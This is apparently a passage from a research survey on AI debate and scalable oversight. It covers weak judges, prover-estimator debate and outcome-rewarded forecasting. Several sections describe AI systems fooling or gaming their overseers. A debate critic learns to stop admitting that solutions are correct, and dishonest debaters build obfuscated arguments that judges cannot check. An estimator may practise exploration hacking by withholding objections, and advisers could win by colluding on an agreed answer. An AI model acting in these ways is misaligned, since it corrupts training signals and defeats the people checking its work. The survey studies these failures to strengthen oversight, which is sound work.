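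The smaller open-weight judges had a cruder weakness. With no belief supplied, Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% accuracy to 47.5% after reading the debates. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the truth came first and 27.3% when it came second. Going first would therefore raise a debater's win rate with this judge by about 40 percentage points, while being right would not help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), an audit of eight AI judges, found that the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the two answers swapped places, but still did so sometimes.

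### Adding more judges

Combining several people's verdicts helped, but only when they did not discuss them. Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, grouped them into threes afterwards, and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Live discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further (63.0% before talking, 62.2% after), although it made people more confident.

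In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, seven judges did no better than three, and forcing three judges to reach a consensus cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer whether or not they were right. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but those judges also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found that juries of AI judges gain little when their errors are highly correlated.

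The hybrid experiment put one person in a chat room with two AI judges, one given the true general belief and the other the false one. Each model argued for one of the two statements. The people's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the discussion, but neither gain was large enough to rule out chance. People who had started with the wrong belief ended at 41.7% accuracy. Discussion made both AI judges less accurate. The one given the true belief fell from 98.8% to 88.4%, and the one given the false belief fell from 32.6% to 24.4%. The models' confidence stayed above 84 out of 100 throughout, so it would have been a poor guide to which of the three to believe. Human confidence was more informative, since 75% of the people who reported at least 85 after a debate were right.

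### When a critic is worth hearing

Carro and colleagues' debaters had to defend whatever statement they received, whereas Elasky and colleagues let a critic read a proposed solution and decide whether to agree. The judge in the Elasky study could see the whole problem, so the critic could help only by making the solution easier to check. The first version of the study covered programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics.

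They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score combines the share of those verdicts that were right with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that received it. If 60.8% of solutions were right, a judge that called every solution correct would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its F1 for "incorrect" would be zero.

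| Task | Debaters / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Solution and critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
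| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues compare full debate with one-sided advice and count five successes out of eight. One of the five, the gpt-oss result in mathematics, is weak. Debate beat one-sided advice there only because the advice made the judge worse, and a judge that read only the solution did just as well as one that saw the debate. By that stricter comparison, debate helped in four cases.

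The failures came from less capable judges. Elasky and colleagues think that below some level of capability, which varies by subject, a judge summarises the critic's argument instead of checking it. In the correct verdicts they reviewed on code, the gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two code pairings where debate failed, the critic was barely better, so the judge had little to learn from it. Debate failed in these pairings even though every model was better at checking solutions than at writing them.

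Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the code and logic pairings where debate worked, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. For scoring a finished answer, one independent critique takes much less work than a full debate and is about as good.

How much the judges checked is less clear. In the pairings that benefited on code and logic, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own. The stronger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when its critic was right and 0.466 when its critic was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because wrong critiques cluster on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues say the judge was probably often accepting the critic's verdict without checking it. In that case, the critic effectively sets the reward. This works while the critic has no stake in the outcome, but in the Google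 DeepMind experiment it did have one, and it learned to stop acknowledging that solutions were correct.

### Advisers who settle it between themselves

If a weak judge mostly follows its advisers, perhaps the advisers should work out the answer together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested this with pairs of strong models on expert-level questions. They kept only the 620 questions on which the two models disagreed and one was right. Over up to five turns, each model looked for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depended, and then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. A weak judge read the exchange and gave the final answer.

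The judges' average accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate, 57.0% after reading independent advice from both models, and 19.6% with no help. This was clearly better than debate, but below the 64.6% they would have reached by always taking the answer of the generally stronger adviser. The result also depended on the advisers. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, resolving the disagreement gave 56.5% accuracy, slightly below the 59.3% from independent advice. GPT-4o readily changed its answer, often from right to wrong.

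The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so it had very little to decide. Suppose, with round numbers, that the advisers agree on the right answer for 60% of questions, agree on a wrong one for 36% and stay divided on 4%. A judge that accepts every agreed answer and guesses on the rest is right 62% of the time, and one that settles every remaining dispute correctly is right 64% of the time. This protocol therefore depends mostly on agreement between the advisers, although a judge gives the final answer. With a stronger judge, standard debate did about three points better.

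Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say both protocols are vulnerable if a model is dishonest. They did no training. If developers rewarded the advisers for a favourable verdict, the advisers could earn it most easily by agreeing on something, since this judge hardly ever objects to an agreement.

### What judge accuracy leaves out

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call their logarithmic measure of how much better an agent scores by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood the "agent score difference". This measure can differ from judge accuracy. In a hypothetical case, an adviser picks one of two possible answers to defend, and the judge accepts that answer if the adviser raises the judge's probability for it above 50%.

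| Situation | How often the adviser defends the truth | Judge's probability for a defended truth | Judge's probability for a defended falsehood | Judge accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 60% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.15 |
| Better-informed adviser | 90% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Same adviser, more trusting judge | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 90% | 0 |

Changing the adviser raises accuracy by 30 points without changing the reward for truth. If the judge then becomes more trusting because the advice has been good, accuracy stays at 90% but the reward for truth disappears, as it did with the judge that believed whatever the AI told it.

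The two measures coincide when identical debaters argue both sides at the same time, because the judge reads the same exchange whichever side is truthful. Carro and colleagues' debate results can therefore be read as either measure. Elasky and colleagues' results need more care because the proposer chooses its own answer. A reader of their post also pointed out that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced. If half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts at random scores about 0.50 when it accepts half of them and 0.40 when it accepts nine in ten.

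In reply, Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results with Youden's J, the share of right solutions that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. This measure is close to an agent score difference for the proposer, and the recalculation confirmed all five gains. But J doesn't hold the question fixed, and the right solutions probably come from easier problems, where the judge is also more reliable.

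Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues held the question fixed in a small test by telling models to argue for the true answer and then for a false one on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their scores use a quadratic formula that equals twice the difference in probability. Halving them gives an advantage for truth of about 0.7 under debate, 0.6 when the judge read one argument, and 0.6 when it relied on its own opinion. When the judge could question a lone adviser, the advantage dropped below 0.2, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead it. The test assumes that a model told to argue for a falsehood does so about as well as one that has learned to deceive.

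### Judges that prefer their own work

Verdicts can also reward an answer for resembling what the judge would have written. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even the models with the weakest answers favored their own, and knowing who had written each answer did not explain this.

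The effect isn't always so strong. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points compared with the other judges, while the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on models from its own family. But even a small preference can matter in training, because if two attempts are equally good, the one that reads more like the judge's own writing gets the higher reward.

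## Recursive debate that asks the judge only about small steps

Weak judges in the experiments so far often accepted an adviser's conclusion without working through the problem. Recursive debate asks the judge to decide only a small part of it. The debaters split the disputed claim into parts, pick one, and repeat until they reach a question the judge can answer directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a company's software while a second system reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces through the function to defend it, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can look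 up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

The reward still comes from a judge's verdict, but the judge now rules on a question they can answer instead of the whole transcript. The danger is that the debaters choose the question. A correct verdict on the library version will not reveal a serious fault elsewhere in the software.

Two other proposals from 2018 also rely on recursive supervision, which uses AI help to break a hard judgement into smaller ones until a supervisor can make each of them. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it up, a job that debate gives to the models, and passing the parts to copies of the current model. Training then rewards the next model for matching their combined answer by itself. In recursive reward modelling, people evaluate a system's work with help from assistants that they trained earlier on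 easier evaluations. The system's reward is the rating that these assisted people would give. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, point out that amplification depends on people to do the splitting, and that recursive reward modelling can carry errors from one stage to the next.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Splitting a claim doesn't help if the debaters can't tell which part is wrong. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must be right. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰). To be 90% sure of the whole argument, a judge would have to be about 99.9% sure of every step.

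Now suppose a dishonest debater has built a 100-step argument with exactly one faulty step, and neither side knows which step it is. Each step on its own is 99% likely to be right, but the argument as a whole certainly fails. If the opponent challenges a step at random, the judge will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100, and the dishonest debater will win.

Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). Their example is a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to know which.

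They doubted this particular trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. Their experiments with human debaters worried them more. They could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. To build one, they would pick a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, argue for it, and repeat.

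The honest arguments looked similar. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to side with the honest debater. Irving and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2018 by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw.

One remedy is to make a debater write out the entire argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument gets, because a person checks only the step in dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have legal contracts in mind, where misplaced commas have cost millions of dollars.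 But the debater must write a document that answers every plausible objection in advance, and recursion was supposed to make that document unnecessary.

### Estimates instead of refutations

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, no longer requires the doubter to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, defends an answer, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true. A debate runs like this:

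1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice's opening reward is proportional to the probability that Bob gave to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the current claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the claim that Alice has just split.
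4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice chooses which subclaim to pursue, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the bottom, the judge answers the last small claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the judge's answer, and whether she called the direction correctly.

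Bob always loses what Alice gains. Most of these checks compare Bob's estimates with one another, which fits a proposal that debate optimises coherence. But if Bob's estimates are consistent and wrong, only the judge's answer at the bottom of the recursion exposes him, so the reward still ultimately depends on the judge's verdict.

The stakes grow at each level by a factor ρ (rho), which also measures how fragile an argument can be. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. In the argument with 100 necessary steps, a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100. If two-thirds of a large set of studies support a drug and the majority decides, ρ is only about 4.

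The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, instead of the probability of each subclaim alone. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and repaired the proof. The revised paper, dated July 2026, lists all three as authors.

For a debate with *d* levels of splitting, the corrected theorem has two halves. If Alice has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it, she can guarantee an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob of comparable computing power who holds her average reward to

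(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + a small error.

So lying on more questions lowers the most she can earn against a good opponent.

### Three trials and one claim

Suppose Alice claims that a tutoring scheme raises exam marks and cites three trials. All three are sound, and the judge would say so if asked about any of them. Under one rule, her claim stands if at least two trials are sound, which makes ρ 1.5. Under a stricter rule, all three must be sound, which makes ρ 3. The designers have set the stakes for ρ = 1.5, so the opening reward is worth up to 0.44, the consistency check up to 0.67 and the judge's answer up to 1.

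| Rule | What Bob does | Opening reward | Consistency check | Judge's answer | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Tells the truth throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Two of three | Denies the claim, then accepts the trials | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Two of three | Denies the claim and says two trials are unsound, but not which | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All three | Denies the claim and says one trial is unsound, but not which | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

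In the third row, Bob has to give each trial only a one-in-three chance of being sound, so he is badly wrong about whichever one Alice takes to the judge. In the last row, he can give each trial a two-in-three chance and still deny the claim consistently. His error on any single trial is then small enough that he is penalized less for lying than for telling the truth.

Setting the stakes for ρ = 3 makes honesty Bob's best policy again, because the opening reward drops to 0.11 and the same lie still loses him 0.33. But Alice's reward for an honest answer also drops to 0.11. With a 100-step argument it would be 0.0001, which is far too weak a signal for training.

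Now suppose the claim is false because of a single flaw hidden among Alice's subclaims, and she doesn't know which one contains it. Bob can spread his doubt evenly across them. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, and Bob is only slightly wrong about it, so she gains very little. In the old protocol, Bob would have had to point to the flaw or lose.

The proof that a good enough Bob exists constructs him by repeatedly finding a test Alice could use to tell his estimates from the truth and adjusting the estimates to defeat it, until no such test is left. Nobody could run this procedure, because it needs the true answers. It shows only that the resulting Bob would not be much larger than Alice. The bound on his size grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only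 when Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to update Bob several times for each update to Alice.

### Sampling instead of estimating

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced Bob's estimates with a simpler procedure. Alice still splits the claim, but she must now state her answer to every subclaim. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the final subclaim, Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer and loses otherwise.

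The sensitivity, called fractional block sensitivity, is the same quantity as ρ in the earlier protocol. For the three trials, it gives the following minimum chances of catching Alice if her main claim is false. The last column assumes that each trial rests on three further claims under the same rule, and so on for five levels, with 243 small claims at the bottom.

| Rule and Alice's answers | Sensitivity | Caught after one level | Caught after five levels |
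|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three, all reported sound | 1.5 | 67% | 13% |
| Two of three, one reported unsound | 2 | 50% | 3% |
| All three, all reported sound | 3 | 33% | 0.4% |

The first row follows because, if the claim is false, at least two of the three trials must be unsound, and Bob picks one of them. Repeating the five-level debate 33 times would catch that lie with 99% probability and require 33 human judgements instead of 243. If the limit is 2, an argument of the third type loses at once, even if all of it is true.

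This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. Honesty is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best policy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's in ways he may have trouble working out. The new guarantee also holds for each question separately rather than only on average over many questions.

Bob no longer needs to know anything about the subject, either. When a reader asked what would happen in prover-estimator debate if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob did not, Irving replied that the two have to be similar models, so that Bob knows what Alice knows. Random sampling removes that requirement, but it also means a knowledgeable Bob does no better than an ignorant one. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better on such an argument if it can learn about human judgement only by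 asking questions, because the number of questions has to grow roughly as ρ^*d*.

If Bob only samples, the second debater may not be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show that a single AI system can prove its answer to a weak verifier if the answer would survive a small share of wrong human judgements. The larger that share, the fewer judgements the verifier has to check, so an answer that would survive 10% errors needs fewer checks than one that would survive only 1%. Their method requires a procedure fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice choose how to split the claim as she goes.

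### Honest arguments that still lose

None of this helps with a long argument in which every step matters. Barnes made this point in 2025, in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), a shorter account of the first protocol. She praised the mathematics but thought it should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the hard part had always been telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol that rejects both kinds is safe but can't use the honest ones. Irving agreed.

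How much this matters depends on how often a true answer has a stable argument, which nobody has measured. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that one exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the answer. The judge must then be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Three trials that used the same faulty exam, for example, are not independent. Barnes conceded that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent evidence.

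Mathematical proofs are the most obvious kind of argument that the protocol doesn't suit, since one bad step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and Irving's full paper suggests giving the mathematical parts of a debate to a proof checker and using the protocol for the rest. That seems sensible, but legal, engineering and financial arguments can also depend on every step in a long series, and most of those steps have no checker.

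When an argument is fragile, even a small bias in the judge's mistakes can also favor the liar. In the five-level tree where every claim is necessary, an honest Alice wins every debate and a liar might win 99.6% of them. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of the true claims at the bottom of the honest argument but none in the dishonest one, the liar would win more often. In the two-of-three tree, where a liar wins at most 87% of the time, the same bias would do little harm.

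### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou used a version of prover-estimator debate to train language models on multiple-choice questions about long passages, and presented the results at an AAAI symposium in 2026. The prover and estimator began as copies of the same Llama model, which had 1 billion parameters in the main runs and 3 or 8 billion in later ones. Stronger commercial models took the place of a human judge, and a majority vote over several checks decided each final claim. Following the theory, Guan and Hou trained the estimator at every iteration and the prover at every fifth.

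Training changed very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the untrained model. With the larger models, the prover's reward stayed near zero and the estimator's errors still varied widely. In a published transcript from the 3-billion-parameter run, the first subclaim did not represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the second was not directly connected to the first. The estimator gave everything a probability near 50%, although it could see the passage.

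The theorem assumes a prover that can split a claim properly and answer every part, and an estimator that plays close to its best reply. These models could do neither. The protocol also gives the estimator the negative of the prover's reward, but Guan and Hou trained it to match the stronger models' labels for the subclaims, with a penalty equal to the squared error. This is closer to ordinary training on labelled examples than to a game between two players.

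Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium are not automatically learnable by models, and that this failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. The first claim is plausible, but their runs are weak evidence for the second. The prover hardly changed during training, so we can't tell from these runs what it would have learned from the incentives. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards among their limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 iterations, which helps explain why nobody had tried this before.

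### What the guarantee needs from outside

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) drafts one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends out a paper. The developer would train it with prover-estimator debate or something similar, and keep training it while it was in use. The draft assumes that a few bad actions could not cause a disaster. Even so, Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques do not make the argument strong, and they leave a blank where evidence that small errors would not change most answers should go.

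The guarantee first needs human input without large systematic errors. The model that would stand in for people in most debates could also add errors. Another reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could steer debates towards gloomy ones. Irving acknowledged that this is a big issue. Debate is a shortcut to the answer people would reach by judging every branch of the argument, so if that answer is wrong, debate will produce the same wrong answer.

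Splitting an argument into small claims also lets Alice use a word in two senses in different branches without the judge noticing, because the judge sees only one claim. Barnes and Christiano addressed this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know which branch the debate had taken. Prover-estimator debate does not include this fix.

A few bad verdicts can also lead to many more wrong answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know the judge's standards in advance and must learn them from one verdict at a time. It constructs problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge errs *k* times. With *d* = 10, twenty bad verdicts could lead to about 200 wrong answers. A learner who was shown the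 answer after each guess, rather than a verdict, would make only about one extra mistake per error in the feedback. These are worst cases, and real tasks may be less sensitive to the judge's errors.

Training must also converge to the equilibrium the theorem describes. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that it would, which is that fast algorithms exist for games small enough to write out as a table. Lechner and colleagues give examples in which debaters never learn the right answers when they oppose each other, but would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated.

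The remaining requirement is that the models try their best strategies. One worry is exploration hacking, in which a model keeps training from reinforcing a high-reward behavior by never trying it. For example, Bob might never raise an objection he would rather people did not know about. Buhl and colleagues have no reliable way to rule this out. One idea is to freeze Alice and train Bob further, then see whether her reward falls.

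Exploration hacking would also undermine the main test of whether training has worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say developers could look at Alice's average reward, which should fall below a known threshold if she lacks sound arguments. But that threshold holds only if Bob plays close to his best. If he holds back, Alice can lie and still earn as much as an honest prover.

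## Forecasts, proofs and tests rewarded by an external result

Every guarantee for recursive debate assumes that the judge is mostly right about the small claims at the bottom of the debate. Resolving a question by an external result needs no judge, and forecasting is the clearest case. For example, no judge can know in March whether a ceasefire will last until June, but anyone can look up the answer in July.

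### Paying for an honest probability

A forecaster gives the probability *p* that an event will happen. Afterwards *y* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and the Brier score is (*p* − *y*)². Lower is better, so a model's reward is usually the score with a minus sign in front. If the event's true chance is *q*, the average cost of saying *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

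The forecaster can't change the first term, which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, forecasters score best on average by stating their real beliefs.

Some natural-looking rewards lack this property. If the model earned *p* when the event happened and 1 − *p* when it didn't, then for an event with a 70% chance, saying 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average and saying 1 would earn 0.70. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that counting how often a forecast falls on the right side of 50% doesn't encourage honest probabilities either, because 51% and 99% then count the same.

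Training can also remove the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule creates. Suppose a model makes two forecasts of the same event, 0.7 and 1, and the true chance is 0.7. The usual training method subtracts the group's mean score from each score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. With only two forecasts, the better one always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1. The forecast of 1 scores better when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.4 and the model learns to be overconfident. If the program only subtracts the mean, the forecast of 1 gets +0.045 when the event happens and −0.255 when it doesn't. Its average advantage is then −0.045, so training favors the honest forecast of 0.7.

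Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. When they divided by the standard deviation, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. The overconfident model gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times at a press event, although in its reasoning it had rated this only as extremely unlikely.

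### Training forecasters on what happened

Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site whose prices can be read as the crowd's probabilities. In a second round they added about 100,000 questions generated by a program. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They trained on the questions in date order and used each one only once, because the model could have memorized the outcomes by a second pass.

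The trained model's Brier score on 1,265 later questions was 0.190 when seven forecasts per question were combined. The score before training was 0.215. In a simulation with a one-share bet on every question, the trained model made $52 on a stake of $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, so the model's forecasts seem to have contained information that the market prices didn't, although the market prices were more accurate overall.

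Scoring a forecast against the outcome rewards only the number, so the text around it can get worse. Some versions of the model switched between Chinese and English mid-sentence or left words unfinished. The researchers added penalties for gibberish and missing explanations, so part of the reward no longer depended on the outcome.

Three of the same researchers and a new colleague later automated the questions and answers as well in *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). A program generated questions from news published before a cutoff date, and a frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked up what had happened. The reward was the log score, which is log *p* if the event happens and log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. This rule is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If the true chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 averages −0.61 and a forecast of 0.999 averages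 −2.07. After training on 5,120 examples, a model with 32 billion parameters improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

A model decides these answers, as a judge would, but this resolver sees later news and never sees the forecast, so the forecaster cannot persuade it. *Future-as-Label* argues that the resolver's mistakes therefore add only noise. That slightly overstates the case, because a forecaster can learn to predict the resolver's consistent mistakes. If the resolver marked every event without press coverage as not having happened, the forecaster would learn to predict press coverage.

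In both projects the events were already over when training began, and the researchers chose what the model could read. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models on events that had not happened yet. At eight each evening the system issued 500 questions that would resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be between 84 and 85 degrees Fahrenheit. The agent had to search the web at least once before answering. The system stored the whole attempt, looked up the outcome 24 and a half hours later, assigned the reward and updated the model. The training ran for eight days with three small open-weight models, and each day's version was then tested on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy and Brier scores generally improved from day to day.

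In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an agent, built on an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. During training, the agent could make up to three web searches per question, but the researchers hid the market price. It received a reward of 1 − (*p* − *y*)² for a forecast, where *p* was the probability it gave for "yes" and *y* was 1 if the answer turned out to be yes and 0 if no. Failing to give a forecast earned 0.55, less than the 0.75 it could always get by saying 50%.

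The table gives Brier scores from the three projects that tested on past questions. The scores are comparable only within a row, because some question sets are much harder than others.

| Test questions | Trained model | Comparison model | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.190 | 0.202 (OpenAI's o1) | 0.151 |
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.179 | 0.211 (Qwen3-235B) | – |
| 265 undecided ones from Polymarket | 0.254 | 0.256 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.189 |

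Afifi and colleagues present the last row as a small model outperforming a frontier model, but someone who said 50% to every question would have scored 0.250 and beaten both. They had kept only questions that the market priced between 10% and 90%, which removed the easy ones. The gap of 0.002 is also too small to rank the two models, because outcomes separate forecasters slowly. If events each have a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 0.7 beats one who says 0.8 by an average of 0.01 per question. On any single question, though, the

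second does better by 0.05 if the event happens, and the first does better by 0.15 if it doesn't. It takes about 340 independent questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

Training helped that agent mainly in other ways. It went from answering 79% of questions to answering almost all of them, and its calibration error, the typical gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.185 to 0.128. When the researchers let the models see the market price, every model scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the crowd, but none reliably beat it. The researchers otherwise hid the price because a reward for accuracy doesn't distinguish research from copying a good source. Han and colleagues did not block betting sites, so their agents may have taken some forecasts from them.

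One of the agent's published runs shows how little an outcome reveals about the reasoning. The question, with a cutoff in June 2026, was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The agent searched for positions from the 2024 campaign and listed what Trump might do if elected among its uncertainties. It gave a probability of 20%, and the question resolved as no. The agent got an excellent score of 0.04, although a judge reading the reasoning would have had good grounds to mark it down.

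### Leaked answers and slow ones

For many questions, scoring a forecast means waiting months or years for the outcome. Testing on past events avoids the wait, but some answers leak. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer isn't yes, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset they examined, and at least 10% in another, leaked their answers this way.

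Search engines leak later information in subtler ways. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently because the engine's ranking reflected what became important later. Afifi and colleagues put three filters between their agent and the web, and the last was a model that checked whether each result revealed too much. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that some risk remains even when researchers mask everything after a cutoff date, because a model may have learned the answer during its original training.

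Live forecasting prevents leaks but favours questions that resolve quickly. Even with a one-day horizon, Han and colleagues could not retrieve an answer on time for 35.65% of their questions, and they dropped those from training. The dropped questions are unlikely to be a random sample, since some concerned postponed or cancelled events. A model trained this way will know more about short-term questions, such as tomorrow's temperature, than about long-term ones, such as whether a new drug will still look safe in ten years.

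Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool resolves questions automatically, and Polymarket has settled some bets incorrectly. If 5% of answers are flipped at random, an event with a true chance of 99% will appear to happen only 94% of the time, and a forecaster will score best by saying 94%. This distortion is small for most purposes, but it is largest for probabilities near 0% or 100%, which include those of the rare disasters that a supervisor may care about most.

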